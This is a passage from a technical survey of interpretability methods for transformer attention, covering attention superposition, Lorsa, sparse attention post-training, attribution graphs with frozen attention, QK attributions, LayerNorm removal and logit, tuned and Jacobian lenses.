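where $d_f$ is the vector that the feature writes and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_f$ are the feature's head loading vector, which gives the mixture of heads that moves it. The weight $w_{f,0}$ lets a feature stay where it is, as in an MLP.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Induction features mostly loaded on known induction heads, which supports treating heads as units. Other features used less obvious mixtures of heads. For example, many attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, perhaps to detect a change between them.

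Jermyn and colleagues then restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also made less sense and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They count this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Part of the gap could arise because a feature that can combine all of a layer's heads has more ways to fit the data than a feature limited to one.

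Features with similar head loading vectors move through the same heads and differ only in the information they carry. Jermyn and colleagues found that groups of such features come in every size, with no natural boundary between small and large. If behaviours came in two types, narrow ones like skip-trigrams and broad ones like copying, the groups should be either small or large. Because their sizes vary so much, a smaller unit of fixed width can't replace the head either.

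The same researchers also looked for representations shared between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4 (the information its heads can copy from each position), one on those of layer 10, and one on both together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, which is about what one would expect if nearly every active feature occurred in both layers.

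Finding a feature in both layers is weaker evidence that the layers perform a task together, because a feature that just persists from layer 4 to layer 10 could also appear in both. Jermyn and colleagues chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may share less. They call all of this work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting.

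*Progress on Attention* concludes that attention superposition probably exists, both within and across layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still suspected this but wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that can't be understood from any single head but can be understood from a few heads together. The transcoder results are averages over many features, and no one has yet analysed such a case in detail.

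### Replacing heads with smaller units

In the autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues, a feature can draw on every head in its layer, so heads are not the units of analysis. This helped clarify a result from the original IOI analysis, where Wang and colleagues knew that induction heads pass on some information about the position of the repeated name, but not what that information was. The autoencoder features suggested that it is whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

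Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name. Outputs from prompts with different names and spacing, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing them. Outputs from a prompt that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. This fits Franco and colleagues' later finding that GPT-2 small uses two mechanisms, depending on which name comes first.

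An autoencoder of this kind takes the output of attention as given, so it can't show how the model computed its attention pattern. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa (He et al.), also learns attention patterns. It replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the original 12 in each layer, and 64 are active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has about 32,000, with 128 active.

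For the prompt "36+62=", six of these units in Llama 3.1 8B carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to first numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to first numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The other three units identify 62 in the same way.

He and colleagues say that about 25% of their units are spread over several of the model's original heads. Their more detailed breakdown for Pythia-160M puts the share at about half. It counts how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of a unit's output:

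| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

The 25% may refer to units that need three or more heads. On either reading, many units fit within one head. A unit spread across several heads isn't necessarily an example of superposition. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally. Both are induction heads that make sense on their own, so this isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

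The units are also partly a product of the method. Each unit can write only one direction, so Lorsa has to split general copying into many pieces, such as induction for last names or for abbreviations. The units aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia-160M (128 in Llama) share QK weights. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions, which suggests that deciding where to attend takes many dimensions. Most of the units never became active, and early attempts to find units that compose through their queries or keys failed. Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it can't find functions shared between layers.

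### Training the model to use fewer connections

One can also change the model so that its heads become easier to study. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of existing models while penalising attention connections. They give each connection a gate that is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$$

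where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the head's query, key and value vectors and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas an ordinary softmax always leaves a little attention on every token. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error near a chosen target. If the error rises above the target, the penalty on connections automatically becomes less important.

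| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Prediction error of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target error for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Both sparse models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so they predict text slightly worse than the originals. In GPT-2 small, which Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 tokens, a head now reads nothing from most positions.

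On a prompt that requires copying a sequence of letters, accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 small but only 9 in the sparse version. Those nine also had cleaner induction patterns. On the other tasks, which included IOI and, for OLMo-7B, a longer version of it, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues ranked the components by patching them one at a time, so these numbers depend on the assumption that components act independently. A better search might find smaller circuits in the original models too.

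Attribution graphs also become simpler. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 small and examined which heads carry the influence from one feature to another. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the influence along a link took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

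These circuits describe the retrained model, and the original may have done the same tasks differently. Even if a task needs fewer heads after retraining, each head may still contribute to as many tasks as before. Checking this would require looking at what the remaining heads do across ordinary text, as Luger and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

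## Treating attention patterns and normalisation as fixed

Even in the sparse models that Draye and colleagues trained, an attribution graph shows which heads carry information from one feature to another, but not why those heads attended where they did. This is because researchers record the attention patterns before drawing the graph and then treat them as constants. They do the same with the number that each normalisation step divides by. With both fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a plain product, and the influences on a feature add up exactly. This works well when the interesting part of a computation happens in the MLPs, but badly when it happens in the attention patterns.

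### A copy of the model for one prompt

When transcoders replace the MLPs outright, their errors grow from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues study single prompts with a local replacement model instead. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to an image generator and set out its construction as three substitutions. In a language model, one first runs the original on the prompt and records its activations. Then:

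1. Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a constant vector, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output on this prompt.
2. Each attention layer keeps its OV matrices but uses the recorded attention patterns instead of computing new ones.
3. Each normalisation step divides by the recorded denominator. Subtracting the mean, in models that do this, is already linear and can stay.

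None of these affects the result on this prompt. The local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly because the constants correct all of the transcoder's errors, however large. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

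The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction and reports that direct effects between features are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns. The approach goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who froze attention patterns in models without MLPs. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used transcoders to extend it to GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

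### What an edge adds up

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each token position, the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder's errors, and the most likely next tokens. For a source feature *s* at position $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature *t* at position $c_t$ and layer $\ell_t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge as

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\text{dec},s}\big)^{\top}\,J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\;W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}$$

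Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the vector with which the target reads the residual stream. The sum over layers is there because a feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen model carries a vector from one place to the other, and it is itself a sum over paths:

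$$J=\sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{i}\pi_i$$

At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, where $\pi_i$ leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, where $\pi_i$ is the recorded attention weight times the head's OV matrix. No path goes through an MLP, because the features replace the MLPs. A single edge can therefore combine a direct connection, several heads in parallel, and chains of heads in different layers.

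A single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training, gives all the edges into a target, so these paths don't have to be listed individually. The edges plus a constant bias add up to the target's input before its threshold is applied.

Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 5 and can reach a "say Sally" feature at the end of the prompt only through one head. The head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Sally", and the product of the decoder, OV matrix and encoder is 0.5, so the edge weight is 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose also that without an earlier "Aunt" feature, the head would have put only 0.1 of its attention on "Sally". The edge weight would then have been 0.25, so the "Aunt" feature is responsible for 1.75 of the 2. The graph attributes none of this to the "Aunt" feature, because it treats the 0.8 as a constant.

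The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. They replace each edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *M* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over routes of any length, is

$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning by influence on the output typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Influence is calculated from absolute values, which discard the signs, so two routes that cancel each other out still count as influential.

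Only active features appear in the graph, so it can leave out part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a known person or place suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher would need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but these aren't in the graph unless the researcher adds them by hand. Error nodes can hide even more of the explanation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the prompt.

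### Two right answers without a reason

Freezing attention has a small visible effect in one of Ameisen and colleagues' main examples. A model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three clear routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features that promote the matching first letters. "National" has hardly any influence on the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

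In other cases the missing part is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, with strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the output. But it doesn't show that the model copied "Sally", rather than another word in the prompt, because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism, called induction, in a two-layer model four years earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could count as a step backwards here.

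In the other case, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to features active on "B" and the tokens after it, which again only shows where the letter came from. A graph for a model that always picked the middle option might look much the same. Through further analysis by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features active on the right option, and interventions showed that the answer depended on them. They proposed that the model attends to whichever option these features are active on, but their graphs couldn't test this.

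### Explaining an attention score with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. Their method relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear: it is linear in the vector at the attending position (the query side) and also linear in the vector at the attended position (the key side). A sparse autoencoder writes each of these vectors as a sum of features:

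$$x_q=\sum_i z^{q}_i d_i+b+\varepsilon_q,\qquad x_k=\sum_j z^{k}_j d_j+b+\varepsilon_k$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, $d_i$ its direction, *b* a constant bias and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}z^{q}_i z^{k}_j\;d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each one shows how much a feature on the query side and a feature on the key side together raise or lower the score. The factor $d_i^{\top}W_{QK}d_j$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can also describe which pairs of features a head is set up to match in general. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses it this way.

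Ge and colleagues had already tried this expansion on induction in GPT-2 small. Their prompt repeats the word "WebM", which the tokenizer splits into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the first "M". The strongest pairs mostly combined a "Web" feature on the query side with a "previous token was Web" feature on the key side, as the standard account of induction predicts.

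The mechanism is less clean in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the second "Aunt", the heads that copy "Sally" seem to combine two rules, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested the more specific rule by changing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. When they pushed the features far enough in the negative direction, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when others stop attending.

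An earlier step has to mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. The heads that do this match "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, so they don't just attend to the previous word. Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of position, but position probably matters when a text contains several titles and names.

Several matches can also contribute independently to one attention score. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features match "token after Mary" features, and "name of aunt or uncle" features match each other, but the cross terms between the two kinds of feature are weak. If the head compared the positions along only one direction, the cross terms would also be strong. A single rule would therefore misdescribe the head even on this one prompt.

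For the question about World War II, the QK attributions support much of the earlier guess. "Correct answer" features on the key side interact with the constant bias on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. These features interact even more strongly with features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. How the model recognises 1945 as correct is still unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from the question.

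### Finding the heads behind an edge

Using QK attributions requires knowing which heads to look at. An edge in the original graphs combines all the heads and chains of heads between two features, and, as in path expansion, there are far too many chains to list.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting checkpoints into the graph. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so an edge can pass through at most one head at a time. The part of the edge that goes through attention is then a short sum:

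$$\sum_{h}a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,A^h(p_t,p_s)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, $O_hV_h$ the head's OV matrix, and $A^h(p_t,p_s)$ its attention from the target's position to the source's. Each term is the head loading of one head, meaning its contribution to the edge.

One example shows why it matters to keep the heads separate. Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The "Yes" traces back to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both receive most of their input from features on the word "banana", and Kamath and colleagues couldn't see from those inputs why the outcomes differ.

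The difference is in which heads attend from the colour to "banana". Concordance heads, as Kamath and colleagues call them, do so when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. In the prompt with "yellow", they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads respond in the same way to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". The model doesn't seem to work out the right colour or sum first and then compare it with the one in the question. A graph that adds up all the heads would miss this mechanism, because the relevant information is in which heads attended.

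Edges are also easier to explain when the model uses fewer connections. In Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2 small, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs (each a head's connection between two positions) than in the original model.

### The price of the repair

Kamath and colleagues had to give up the linear steps through MLPs that transcoders provided, because sparse autoencoders on the residual stream describe an MLP's input and output but not how one turns into the other. The two have to be linked by a gradient, which describes the effect of very small changes around the current prompt. The resulting edge may be hard to interpret or hold only for that prompt. Using a separate autoencoder for each layer also brings back the duplicate features that cross-layer transcoders were meant to remove.

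Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that kept the transcoders for the MLPs. One adds sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, and the other uses multitoken transcoders, in which features move along mixtures of heads. With both, errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

QK attributions also explain scores from before the softmax, but what a head copies depends on its attention afterwards. In the "red kite" example, the matching position got about 95% of the attention. If another position's score also rose to 4, the matching position's share would drop to 49%, even though its score and the feature pairs that explain it would be unchanged. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to another. The method computes the scores for every position, but the researcher has to search through them by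 hand, and a single score consists of 10,000 pairs if 100 features are active on each side.

### Other ways to take attention scores apart

Several methods from 2026 split attention scores without using a sparse autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that the researcher chooses, such as the category an item belongs to. They pair each query *q* with two kinds of keys *k*, which differ in whether this property matches the query but are otherwise comparable, and compute

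$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

Anything the two kinds of keys share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which the head compares the property.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained to find a token by two hidden properties. If the head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each, and swapping both properties between two tokens moved all the attention from one to the other. The properties overlapped when the head had too few dimensions, and the method then failed to separate them properly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, they found such directions for categories and for which items in a text belong together. The method also measures how much of an attention score the chosen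 properties leave unexplained. But it can only find properties that someone has thought of, and these may not match the ones the model uses.

Braun and colleagues obtain the pieces from the weights, by splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents with a reading direction *v* and a writing direction *u*. For two positions that are $\tau$ tokens apart, the score of head *h* is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(v_c^{\top}x_q)\;\big(u_c^{h\top}R_\tau\,u^h_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'}^{\top}x_k)$$

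where $u^h$ is the part of *u* that belongs to head *h*, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation by which many current models represent distance. The formula therefore includes the effect of position, which Kamath and colleagues left out, and the same pair of subcomponents can act in many heads at once.

In the second layer of Braun and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on nearly every token, and together they raise the attention scores of nearby tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the last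 such boundary. One of the heads has a clear previous-token pattern on its own, so the behaviour can make sense from a single head, but explaining each head separately would mean explaining the same mechanism several times.

UNPACK, the method introduced in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), requires neither trained features nor interventions. It starts from the output and assigns credit to earlier heads and MLPs in proportion to their contributions, including those to attention scores. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it gave the right name the most credit in 97% of prompts and recovered three known links between groups of heads. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the right name came first on every prompt. However, some of the shares are set by convention rather than measured. When UNPACK follows a head's query, key and value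 together, it gives each a third of the credit. It also works with whole heads and MLPs, so it can show that a head affected an attention score but not what information the head supplied.

### Testing the frozen model against the original

The local replacement model always matches the original on an undisturbed prompt, so the only informative test is to disturb both models and compare them. Ameisen and colleagues did this in two ways, which measure different things.

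For the more direct comparison, they made the same intervention at one token position in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then measured how the activations in later layers changed. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is what two vectors of equal length at this angle would give (2 − 2 × 0.8), so the local model may get the size of the effect about right one layer after the intervention.

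The agreement gets worse with each further layer. Errors in direction grow gradually, while errors in size can become enormous, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the number that later layers divide by, which limits the change's effect. The local model keeps that number fixed, which removes this limit.

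This test doesn't measure the error that freezing attention introduces, because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns in the original model. The agreement would probably have been lower if they had let those patterns change.

The other test checks whether the graph's influence scores predict what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed, relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect, which compares their rankings, was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects. This doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect, and they can't predict its direction because they have no sign.

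When the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both follow from the same linear weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only indirect effects really test the graph. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C. In such experiments, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation before the output changed much. They take this as a sign that their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

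These results support using the graphs to find candidate mechanisms and to predict effects a few layers ahead, but not treating a long chain of edges as a quantitative prediction.

Braun and colleagues tested their own graphs, which consist of weight subcomponents, more harshly. Their model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". A graph with only six subcomponents raises this to 90% when all the others are switched off. But when they searched for the most damaging combination of other subcomponents to switch partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. A graph built to withstand this kind of search needed 150 subcomponents. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they are not a complete explanation, because the model also uses many others to suppress different continuations.

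### Removing normalisation from the model

Another way to deal with the denominators is to remove them. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. Doing this to every LayerNorm at once breaks the model, so they do it one at a time and keep training the model in between so that it recovers.

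The table compares the prediction errors of the resulting models with those of models that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't play a substantial role in how these models predict text. This holds for ordinary text, but on a broader collection, the average error of the XL model without LayerNorm jumped to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences. Its median error barely changed.

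The denominators in these models are constant, so freezing them introduces no error. This makes the models a useful baseline for measuring the error that freezing introduces elsewhere. Baroni and colleagues removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this with the change that direct logit attribution predicts from a frozen denominator. On average, the prediction was off by 49% of the size of the true effect, while in the model without LayerNorm it was exact.

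The error doesn't go away for small components. With RMSNorm, adding a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream *x* changes the normalised vector by

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}-\frac{x\,(x^{\top}\delta)}{\sigma\,\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

and freezing keeps only the first term. The second term vanishes if $\delta$ is at right angles to *x*. Otherwise it shrinks in step with the first, so the relative error stays the same. The 49% may not carry over to differences between logits, though. A change in $\sigma$ rescales every logit, including whatever all tokens have in common, and this part cancels out when one logit is subtracted from another.

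Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was just as inaccurate in the model without LayerNorm, although researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the error. They compared the method's estimates with real patching on 480 indirect-object prompts. The main errors probably come from the other nonlinearities, in the attention softmax and the MLPs. This suggests that holding attention patterns constant in an attribution graph is a more serious simplification than holding normalisation denominators constant, at least in GPT-2 small on this task.

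The models without LayerNorm aren't exact substitutes for the originals either. GPT-2 medium became noticeably more confident in its predictions, and Baroni and colleagues traced part of this to its "confidence neurons". These neurons in the last MLP write large vectors but raise or lower all logits about equally, so their direct effect on the probabilities is close to zero. They affect predictions by changing the denominator. If such a neuron doubles the length of the final vector, every logit difference halves. In the toy model, "Mary" would then be less than 4 times as likely as "John", instead of 13 times. Ablating the three strongest confidence neurons one at a time made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. An attribution graph with frozen denominators would also miss these neurons' role in the original model.

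## Reading the residual stream as a sum of meaningful directions

With normalisation removed or held fixed, the contributions of a model's components add up exactly to its logits. Researchers who call the residual stream "linear" can mean several things, including this sum, the assumption that each feature corresponds to one direction, and the assumption that the unembedding matrix, which the model uses only at the end, can translate the stream at any layer into words. Neither assumption follows from the sum, and each may hold for some features, layers and models and fail for others.

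### Contributions that never reach the output

Direct logit attribution leaves out everything that happens between a component and the end of the model. This does no harm as long as the component's output stays in the residual stream, but a later component can erase that output by reading it and writing its negative.

Suppose an early head adds 3 along the direction that separates "bottom" from "top" in the output, perhaps because the next layer uses that direction as a signal for something else. A later head removes that signal by adding −3, and the last MLP then adds 1. If we ignore normalisation, the three contributions sum to 1.

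| | Normal run | Early head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | +3 | 0 |
| Clearing head | −3 | 0 |
| Last MLP | +1 | +1 |
| "bottom" minus "top" | 1 | 1 |

Attribution credits the early head with three times the whole logit difference, yet removing the head leaves the prediction unchanged. There is no error in the sum. Even the direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues define it, is 3, because their definition holds the clearing head at −3. The mistake is to treat this number as the head's share in the decision. (An experimenter who ablated the early head might also think that the model had repaired itself, when the clearing head had merely run out of things to clear.)

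GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so space there is limited. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space by deleting information that later layers no longer need, a role they called "memory management".

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a head's output *b* is present in the stream *a* with the ratio

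$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully there and 0 if it is gone. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 2 in the first layer stayed close to 1 until the third layer, whose attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and in the median case they removed 90.7% of the early head's output between them.

To check whether these six heads were responding to the early head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors the six heads copy from and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third attention layer was then 0.91, so most of the clearing depends on the early head's output.

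Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which attribution would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model scores "bottom" 1.07 higher than "top", and attribution assigns part of that difference to the early head. But when they fed this head unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed across the typical range of 300 trials. If the head had been using the prompt, it should have lost its contribution, as four other high-scoring heads did when given unrelated text.

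Janiak and colleagues built these prompts to expose the problem, and their evidence concerns one head in a small model, so it doesn't show how common such clearing is. They advise averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out, and using activation patching as a second check. The IOI dataset already varies the names in this way, which partly protects attributions computed on it.

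### Translating a middle layer into words

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the model. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. If $F_{\ell'}$ is what layer $\ell'$ adds, the model's real logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{\ell'>\ell}F_{\ell'}\Big)$$

and the lens drops the sum, leaving $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$. It gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. As *PatchLens* points out, later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and information that they do use may never rank near the top.

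The logit lens works quite well in GPT-2, where its predictions approach the final one fairly steadily. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found it much less reliable in other models. On a sample text, it showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

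The lens also has a systematic bias towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the model's own average prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Part of the trouble is that the later layers add something on average, whatever the text, and the lens leaves it out. The other part is drift, since the same information may lie along different directions in different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

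$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained these corrections so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens came closer to the final output than the logit lens did and had much less bias. A correction trained for one layer usually also works in nearby layers, which suggests the drift is gradual.

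This training goal makes the tuned lens less useful for seeing intermediate steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". If a linear map can already predict "Austin" from the vector that holds "Texas", training rewards a tuned lens for showing "Austin". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

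The critics proposed the Jacobian lens instead. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t* changes the final stream at the same position and later ones. They average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

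The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. Averaging over many contexts removes effects specific to how any one prompt uses a concept and keeps the vector's general effect on what the model is likely to say, now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

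The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token. Its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Barez and colleagues note that its directions are also useful for interventions, unlike those of the earlier lenses.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a limit on how much of the stream can be read in words. Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of the stream they describe. If researchers suppress the part the lens describes, the model can still write fluently and draw many inferences, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning. So a good lens may show much of the deliberate reasoning and miss most of the rest. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task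 when an experimenter adds them to its activations. These vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens can't decode them.

### Writing a feature and reading it back

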